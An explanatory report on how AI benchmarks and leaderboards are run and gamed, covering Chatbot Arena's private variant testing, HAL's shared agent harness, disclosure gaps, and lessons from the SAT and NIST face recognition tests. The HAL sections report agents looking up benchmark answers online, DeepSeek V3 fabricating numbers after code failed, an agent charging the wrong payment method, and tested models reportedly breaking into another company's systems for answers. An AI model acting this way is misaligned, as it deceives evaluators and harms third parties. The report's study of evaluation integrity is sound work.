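Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote on the models' answers, so it has no answer key that could be wrong and no fixed set of questions that could leak. The prompts are mostly new and every model goes through the same procedure, but a developer can test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the best score.

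Researchers at several universities, led by UC Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena, and a company called Arena now runs it.

### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena turns these votes into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for contests between pairs. If models A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that A wins is

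P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

When two models have equal ratings, each wins half of their matchups. A model rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points higher wins only 51.4%. Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models never matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common.

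The method assumes that the models' relative strengths stay the same whatever people ask, but the prompts change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retires a model before such a change, the model's rating still depends on the old prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, one of which beat another 90% of the time on one type of task but 20% on a second. Retiring one model before the second type became common changed the four models' ranking.

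Voters can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a correction for each bias to its formula.

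### Meta's 27 variants

Most of the evidence on private testing comes from Singh and colleagues, who analysed about two million votes on 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, so they had an interest in the result and access to data that outsiders lacked.

The public data left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model for its name and developer. Arena discards votes when a model names itself, so this did not affect the rankings. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models gave Meta as their developer and ten gave Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. The counts are approximate because such answers can be wrong and 14 other models gave no usable answer.

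Meta ran these tests shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues write in the conference version of their study that one company tested 27 variants before it made public a model that ranked second on the leaderboard. That model differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Chatbot Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the downloadable version to the site.

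### Unequal access to prompts

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published weights had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests, whereas the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Private variants also bring in more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

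Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site.

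| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain was specific to Arena. But MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion, because a model could become a much better conversational assistant without learning more facts. A better check would have used prompts from outside Arena and votes from people who don't use it.

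### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of about the same strength. Ignoring ties, each variant's win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one rating point changes the win rate by about 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6.3 points.

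The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true level, so the company's best variant will look about 13 points better than it is. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error would be larger and the overestimate would be 22 points. The overestimate grows more slowly as variants are added. It averages 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50.

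A model that leads another by 13 points is only slightly better, winning 52% of their contests. But 13 points can move a model several places where ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

In practice a company's variants differ, and some of the winner's lead is then real. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation *τ* and each score has a standard error *σ*, the top scorer of 27 will be about

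2 × √(*τ*² + *σ*²)

points above the variants' true average. A share *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, this gives:

| True spread of the variants (*τ*) | Lead of the top scorer | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ a lot, private testing mostly helps the company find its best one. The company still has an advantage over a rival that enters a single model without knowing how voters will react. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that this advantage can put a weaker family of models above a stronger one. But if the company releases the variant it chose, that variant's rating is a mostly accurate measure of how much Arena's voters like it.

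### The operators' reply

The first version of the study estimated the gain from private testing at more than 100 points. Arena objected that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points from the simple calculation above. The revised study estimated the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants.

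These numbers differ mainly because they measure different things. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance would produce with thousands of votes each. Unless the simulated variants had very few votes, most of that gain must come from real differences between them. Arena's simulation used identical variants, so it measured only luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, distinguishes luck from real differences and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

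Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from universities and inferred that only some developers knew private testing was available. Universities may also have had fewer models to test.

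The study called private testing an "unstated policy", but Arena pointed out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The study also has a point, because Arena promised in the same response to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants. In the 2024 policy, LMSYS, which then ran the site, had also promised to make the selection of models public enough for others to reproduce the analysis.

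Arena had a stronger objection to the training experiment. The study's summary had reported a gain of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", but the experiment used ArenaHard, with an AI judge rather than human votes. The conference version names ArenaHard instead. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training a model to score higher on ArenaHard will raise its Arena score by the same amount.

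Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models on the leaderboard, which left out models such as Llama whose weights are public. Arena's own figure was 40.9%. It also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This explains some of the gap in contests, but the companies behind those models still receive more prompts. The Decoder reports that Arena's operators see nothing wrong with using such data to suit "millions of people's preferences".

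### The rules since then

Arena initially planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, it has applied the label "preliminary" to the score of any model it tested anonymously before release, until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

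New votes reduce the effect of luck gradually if Arena adds them to the old ones, as its policy implies. If luck has added 13 points to a rating based on 3,000 votes, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 8 points, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to about 1. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the excess immediately. Arena has used a cut-off date at least once. In July 2026, it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog does not give a reason.

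Developers can still test several variants privately, and Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on the number. A private test runs until the variant has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, and only the developer gets the result. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Cohere (2025) had recommended limiting the number of private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three, and disclosing every attempt. Arena has adopted neither recommendation, though it now keeps a public list of retired models, as Cohere also suggested.

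Another change addresses the confusion over Llama 4. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. According to Arena's *FAQ*, this data includes prompts, votes and the pairs of models, but not full conversations. Because outsiders get only a fraction of the votes, they can test the method but cannot recompute the current ranking. Developers of unreleased models get conversation data from their tests. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited these samples to 20% of the votes, while the current version gives no percentage.

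Arena also now earns money from the companies it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI laboratories and other businesses pay it for detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. Customers also get samples of the underlying feedback, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is the kind of conflict of interest that Bansal and Maini warned about. It is not evidence that paying customers rank higher, but the published data is too incomplete to rule that out.

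### Registering every attempt

Arena could require developers to register every variant publicly before its first vote, and could then publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants. Code names would keep the models anonymous during the test. Similarly, medical researchers register clinical trials so that they cannot quietly drop the ones that fail.

If readers had all the scores, they could estimate how much of a winner's lead was luck. Suppose the scores of 27 registered variants have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. Chance then accounts for (6.3 / 8)², or 62%, of the variance. If the top variant leads the average by 16 points, readers should discount about 10 of them. Readers couldn't make this estimate from the number of variants alone, because it doesn't show how much the variants differ.

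Registration would be harder to enforce for closed models. A company could change the model behind its endpoint during a test and so try two variants under one name. Cruz and Aji would go further and limit each participant to one entry, fixed before anyone sees the questions.

A company could also use ArenaHard or its own paid raters to choose among hundreds of variants in-house before registering one. Any luck in that selection would not carry over to the Arena score, since the votes there would be new. But the company would still be selecting for what Arena's voters like, and could use past prompts from the site to do so. A register would not give smaller developers the same data, or stop people who recognise a company's model from voting for it dishonestly.

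Arena could remove luck from the published score without a register of tested variants, by discarding the votes cast before release. A register would be more useful for showing how hard a company had tried to please Arena's voters. If Meta had registered its 27 variants, readers in April 2025 would have had reason to ask whether Llama 4 ranked second because it was a better model in general or because Meta had tuned it for the site.

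## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and its shared harness

Arena tests every model with the same procedure, but developers choose their own procedures when they test their models before a release. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used 477 from o3-mini onwards, and Google seems to have used all 500 for Gemini 3.

The tools and the number of trials differed too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. Anthropic removed the planning tool for Claude 4 and turned off the model's reasoning, then tested Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Anthropic averaged the score over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI averaged over 4 trials and Google over 10.

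### How much the settings matter

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, and its developer then drops 23 tasks. If the model had solved all 23, its score becomes 377 out of 477, or 79.0%. If it had failed them all, its score becomes 400 out of 477, or 83.9%. If the developer drops tasks because they don't run properly on its computers, the score will probably be near the top of this range, since the model would have failed most of those tasks.

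Averaging over more trials makes the score steadier but does not raise its expected value. A model that always solves 60% of the tasks and solves each of the others half the time would average 80%, with a standard error of 1.4 points for one trial, 0.6 for five and 0.3 for 25.

How a developer combines the trials can matter much more. On AIME, an American maths contest, OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers for o1 and the most common of 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently stopped doing this and given the model tools. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice, the most common of 8 answers will be right about 90% of the time, and the most common of 64 almost always.

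Readers often cannot tell which settings produced a score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still did not know which score to cite.

### One harness for nine benchmarks

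Researchers led by a team at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models under the same conditions. It tests *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps, for example by running commands or clicking on links. A model's *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that lets it do this. The scaffold is the part of the harness that the model works with. The rest of the harness assigns the tasks and scores the results.

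*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes HAL's harness, which sets up a separate computing environment for each task and starts the agent. The harness records every call to the model and its cost, then marks the answer with the benchmark's own scoring rules. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. Anyone can download the code and plug in another agent.

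The first round covered nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. It took 21,730 *rollouts*, each one agent's attempt at one task, and cost about $40,000. The team skipped Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark, Online Mind2Web, because that run alone would have cost about $20,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

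Kapoor and colleagues found that higher spending often brought little gain in accuracy. The most expensive run was among those with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

The scaffold also made a large difference. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Because both the model and the scaffold differed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from either. When the model was kept the same, scaffolds written for one benchmark beat HAL's general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents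 reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified.

More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference, about half of the comparisons would come out this way by chance, and ties would add a few more. The result therefore suggests that the benefit was small, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning did harm. The "high" setting also gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

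Most of HAL's scores come from a single run, because the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much to repeat. The short version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Its top three entries score 72%, 68% and 68%, which is too close to show which agent is best.

### What the logs revealed

HAL keeps a full log of each run. The team searched 2,184 of these logs with Docent, a program that uses a language model to read each log and flag behaviour that matches a written description. The team then improved the descriptions and checked samples by hand.

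In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent came across the official answer online. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, though their examples are less clear-cut. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the benchmark's page after finding it in a web search. The model noted that the page was for testing AI systems, then searched for evidence that the answer was right. In another case, GPT-4.1 found an answer and did not use it. Eight cases would barely change the scores, and no one could have detected this behavior from the scores alone.

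Evaluators can block known pages, but this may not be enough for more capable agents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, models being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 broke into another company's systems to look for answers. Evaluators must therefore also keep the test items from the model itself.

Other agents made up their results. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors with a paper's code, then typed in its own numbers and reported them. Agents also failed in ways that would have been costly in real use. At a simulated airline help desk, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The benchmark scores this as zero, the same as a refusal.

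The logs also showed that many failures may have had little to do with the model. On three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 40% to 56% of the tasks they failed. The team could not rerun those tasks with the obstacle removed, so it could not tell how many the agents would have failed anyway.

The most serious discovery concerned TAU-bench, the source of the airline tasks. Its official code includes an agent that sees a few worked examples before it starts, and some of these came from the test itself. This affected everyone who used the agent, including the HAL team, which had already spent $1,000 on runs with it and had to throw out the results.

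People who checked samples of Docent's flags agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. These checks covered whether agents followed instructions and verified their work, but not whether they took shortcuts. The team also did not measure how many cases Docent missed, so there may be more than eight. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others on how to build a search tool like Docent and test it before relying on it.

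### Releasing the logs without spreading the items

A log contains the task and often the answer, so publishing it in plain text could put both into the training data of future models. The website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* therefore encrypts the complete logs it publishes, which leaves web scrapers with unreadable data. It also provides a script that lets researchers decrypt the logs with a few commands.

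This protects the items only against accidental contamination. A developer can still get them by running the script, and so could an agent with web access and a command line. The risk for HAL is small because its tasks were largely public already. For AssistantBench and another benchmark, GAIA, it used the public questions instead of the private test sets behind the official leaderboards. The owner of a private test set could not release logs in this way without giving up the set's secrecy.

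Outsiders can check an unusual amount of HAL's work. They can read the code, follow an agent step by step and dispute how the harness marked an answer. On the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a tick marks each result that HAL's team has reproduced, including results submitted by other people. But outsiders cannot see what a provider is running behind an endpoint. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, and kept the endpoint's name. Another service could switch between more and less compressed copies of the same model from one call to the next.

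### When the same scaffold is unfair

HAL's approach assumed that a scaffold that works for one model will work about as well for another. In late 2025 the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with its standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team's account of what followed, gives these scores:

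| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The older Opus 4.1 scored nine points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but 36 points lower with Claude Code. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the nine-point gap is only four tasks and could be chance, but the 36-point gap is 16 tasks and almost certainly reflects a real difference. A reader of the original leaderboard would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's newer model was no better at this work.

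The team does not know why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, in which case results from the shared scaffold are lower than what customers would get with Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. The shared scaffold would then be out of date, and a better one might solve the problem.

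The marking also had errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers close to those results. In some cases the three results were identical, so the harness rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had more than one valid reading. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks and removed a ninth, which depended on data that was no longer online. These changes raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for that run, so comparing the 95% with other models' scores would be unfair.

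Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough for the errors to matter. The team now recommends manually checking the remaining tasks that strong agents fail. It also planned to open a private test set based on different papers, which it had reserved for when agents passed 80%.

A fault in a shared harness can affect some models more than others and so change their ranking. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 followed this instruction so strictly that it sometimes withheld answers it had found. This lowered its score, while models that ignored the instruction lost no points.

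*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to separate the harness's contribution to a score from the model's. For each important decision, such as whether to retry a failed request or when to submit an answer, an evaluator records whether the harness or the model makes it. The evaluator can then hand more of these decisions to the model and run the test again. If the score drops sharply, much of the original score depended on the harness. An AI tool for drafting these records classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly in each of three trials, but the trials covered only the study's own reference harnesses.

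By 2026, HAL had recorded 26,597 rollouts, but the team had stopped adding new models. HAL's rankings are therefore a poor guide to current models. The team now studies reliability, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way each time and fails without doing much damage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which agents tried each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

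An average score doesn't show this. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of tasks, and another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both average 70%. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks, but the second on only about 17%. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

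### What benchmark papers disclose

HAL's logs record the settings that readers of most other results have to guess. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to measure how much information is missing. They examined the public code and introductory papers for eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions. They scored each of five kinds of information 1 if the paper disclosed it, 0.5 if it did so partly, and 0 if it did not.

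| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness, which they scored only for the agent benchmarks, lowers that group's average. By their own figures, though, the agent average would be slightly lower without that row, at 0.36. Most of the gap between the agent benchmarks and the older ones comes from the scores for cost and for details of the benchmark's version and tasks. The older benchmarks also benefited from generous marking on cost. MBPP, a set of programming exercises, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero although it reported that too. If MBPP had also got zero, the older benchmarks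 would average 0.59.

One person did all the scoring and had to rely on abstracts and code pages for two agent papers that would not load properly, so the exact averages mean little. It is more informative that none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Several named the environment with a label that its owner can later attach to different software. A *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the files themselves, would let someone confirm years later that they had the same environment.

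The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, but many of the scores people quote come from developers' release announcements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that a harness should write a file listing all its settings after every run, and that leaderboard operators could ask for this file along with the score. They supply a template and code for two existing harnesses. Complete files would have shown at once that one laboratory used 477 tasks and another 489, though they would not have made the scores comparable.

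### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, published in January 2026, calls for much of the same information. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) lists the draft's principles for running a test, which include making models comparable, preventing cheating and controlling costs, since more reasoning can inflate a score. The draft describes whether to allow internet access as an especially important decision because a model may find the answers online. It also recommends that evaluators state the uncertainty of their scores and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

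The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as the average, and describes the release of logs as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers support this but want NIST to go further. They would require evaluators to run each task several times, whereas the draft treats the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and precision. They also argue that outsiders need the logs to judge whether an agent is safe, because its score may not reflect an unauthorised payment.

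An evaluator who follows all of this guidance must still choose between a common scaffold and the one that suits each model best. Some leaderboards have chosen the second. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex and Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, and gives the version number of each. Readers can see which combinations they are comparing, but they can't tell whether a higher score is due to the model or the scaffold.

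### Two scores from an outside tester

One proposed remedy is for an independent organisation to run the benchmarks that developers quote when they release a model. It would test each model in a standard set-up, test it again with the developer's own tools if the developer wished, and publish both scores. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, readers would have seen 42% and 78% side by side. ARC Prize already does something similar for ARC-AGI-3.

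Under this proposal, a developer would give the tester access to a model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks to run. The tester would commit to publishing the results on release day. Ideally, several non-profit organisations would do the testing, each with specialists in a field such as coding or biosecurity. Companies, governments and donors would all fund them, so that no tester depended on a single funder, and the companies would have no seats on their boards. Until such organisations exist, the developers could agree on common settings and publish joint results.

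The model for this is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo did five months later. Carmakers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. AI developers have less reason to join while they can all choose flattering settings, but large customers could insist on independent scores before signing a contract.

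The comparison with cars has limits. Carmakers know the crash tests in advance, and a car built to pass them protects its passengers better in that kind of crash. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers does not gain the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so an outside tester would still need fresh or hidden items, and would have to trust the developer not to keep them. The tester would also need a way to confirm that the developer later released the same model that was tested.

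## Hidden questions with a published design in the SAT and NIST's face recognition tests

Outside organizations have long run tests with hidden items. The College Board keeps questions for the SAT, the American college-admission exam, secret until students take it. NIST has tested companies' face recognition software since at least 2002, mostly on photos the companies never see. Universities and government agencies rely on the results of both, although they could not reproduce them.

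### What the College Board publishes about the SAT

Students take the SAT under supervision, and the College Board forbids them to share the questions, partly because it can save money by reusing a test that has stayed secret.

The College Board is much more open about the SAT's design than about its questions. As Truong and colleagues describe, it publishes detailed specifications of the test, its reasons for measuring those skills, and validity studies, which examine whether the scores mean what they are supposed to mean. Some of these studies follow students through college and compare their SAT scores with their grades, including within demographic groups. Colleges can make the same comparison for their own students, and a College Board service called ACES helps them do it.

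This kind of check doesn't require seeing the questions. If the scores predict grades well, the test measures something useful to colleges. But the check is too coarse to find a single bad question, since one wrong answer in the key to a 50-question test hardly changes how well the scores predict grades. AI benchmarks rarely have even this check, because their owners seldom have an outcome like college grades to compare the scores with.

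### New York's disclosure law

In 1979 New York passed a "truth in testing" law after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups. Education Week (1990) reports that the law required testing companies to file their tests and validity studies with the state. Students could obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct answers. Supporters of such laws argued that students could then learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers.

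The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT for the College Board, fought the bill, sending state legislators more than 100 pages of arguments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing Truth or Consequences*. An ETS officer complained that the bill was too sweeping, that copying the tests would take millions of sheets of paper, and that the cost was unknown. The College Board and the council behind the law-school test also warned that they expected to make severe cuts in test dates, which threatened the alternative dates for students who observe the Saturday Sabbath, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Strategy Developed to Protect Rights of Observant Students*.

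The objection about cost had some substance, because a company cannot reuse a test once it has disclosed the questions. In 1983 the College Board announced that it would stop offering nine of its 14 subject tests in New York, including physics, Latin and Hebrew. All nine had fewer than 5,000 takers. The law required the College Board to disclose one test in each subject at least every three years, and Education Week (1983) gives the cost of writing a new one as $40,000 to $60,000. If New York's students had to cover a $50,000 replacement every three years, each would pay about $3 in a subject with 5,000 takers a year, but $33 in one with 500. New York later relaxed the rule for these tests, requiring only a complete sample test in each subject.

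Disclosure also affected the number of SAT dates. In 1990 a federal judge ruled that New York could not force the owner of the medical-school admission test to disclose it, because the requirement infringed copyright. A new lawsuit sought the same protection for the SAT. Education Week (1990) reports that the College Board promised to add two undisclosed test dates in New York if the suit succeeded, and to keep releasing the tests from the existing four dates.

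The law now contains a similar compromise. According to the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, if the College Board offers seven or more regular SAT dates a year, it has to disclose the tests from only four of them, and it must tell students in advance which four. But the rule counts only paper-and-pencil sittings, and the College Board has since moved the SAT to computers, so it is unclear how much the College Board still has to release.

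### The errors that students found

The best-known error was in the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT that about 830,000 students took in October 1980. Question 44 showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. All their faces except the square were equal equilateral triangles. Students had to work out how many exposed faces the solid would have if someone joined the pyramids at a triangular face.

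ETS's answer was seven. The pyramids have four and five faces, and joining them hides two of the nine. Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reports that Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five and built a model to prove it. Two faces of the four-faced pyramid lie flush with two faces of the five-faced one, so each pair forms a single flat face. The angle between neighbouring faces is about 70.5° in the four-faced pyramid, and the angle between neighbouring triangles is about 109.5° in the five-faced one. These add up to exactly 180°.

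ETS accepted Lowen's answer in 1981 and raised almost 250,000 scores, at a cost of $110,000. So about 30% of the students had lost credit for a correct answer. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that a graduate student then defended a third answer, eight, by placing one pyramid inside the other. An ETS spokesman agreed that eight was also correct, but ETS refused to change the scores again.

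According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Daniel in the examiners' den*, this was the first time ETS had let students see the answers after a college aptitude exam. ETS's own checks would probably have kept missing the error. Wainer (1981), in the ETS study *Pyramid Power*, analysed nearly all the students' answers and found that even detailed statistics would not have pointed to the wrong key. Testers often look for questions on which strong students do unexpectedly badly, but here many strong students presumably also answered seven. The owner of a hidden AI benchmark who looks only for odd patterns in the scores could miss errors in the same way.

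Disclosure exposed another error in 2019, after a student bought a report with the questions and answers from the May SAT and reviewed it with a tutor. Compass Prep, the tutoring company, says the College Board had accepted only the whole numbers from 10 to 14 for one question and marked answers such as 12.5 wrong. The tutor disputed the scoring.

Such errors do not seem to have been common. When a student found an ambiguous algebra question in the late 1990s, Tes (1997) called it the first known mistake in the SAT in 15 years. The College Board and ETS gave an extra 30 points to an estimated 45,000 students. But the SAT has an advantage over private AI benchmarks, because very large numbers of students read every question and some will notice an error. Hardly anyone outside the owner's staff reads a private benchmark's questions.

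### How NIST tests software on photos that vendors never see

NIST runs two main face recognition tests. In *1:1 verification*, the software compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In *1:N search*, it searches a large collection of photos for one person, for example to identify someone in a crime-scene photo. The programme was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) explains that the submission rules stayed the same when the name changed.

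A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST first checks that the program produces the same output on a few sample images as it did for the developer. It then measures the program's speed, runs it on the hidden photos and publishes the results. The program may not learn from the photos or contact a server. If NIST catches a program trying to make a connection, NIST will stop all tests of that developer's software and delete the reports on them, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

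The developer therefore never receives the photos, whereas an AI developer does receive a benchmark's questions when an evaluator uses its endpoint. This works because face recognition companies are willing to give NIST their software. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST protects the software as a trade secret and may not share it without permission. Leading AI developers have not accepted such an arrangement for their models' weights.

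NIST also limits how much developers can learn from their scores. Each may submit only one program every four months, a limit meant partly to slow tuning to the test data. At that rate, a company would need almost nine years to try 27 versions, the number that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before a single release. A developer can withdraw quietly before NIST receives its software, but after that NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name.

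Besides a ranking, the published results include error rates for different kinds of photos and groups of people, along with speed and memory use. Outsiders can use these details to spot problems that an average would hide. In the slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) shows that one program wrongly matched photos of two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, but once in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that such differences persisted in the September results.

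### What outsiders cannot check at NIST

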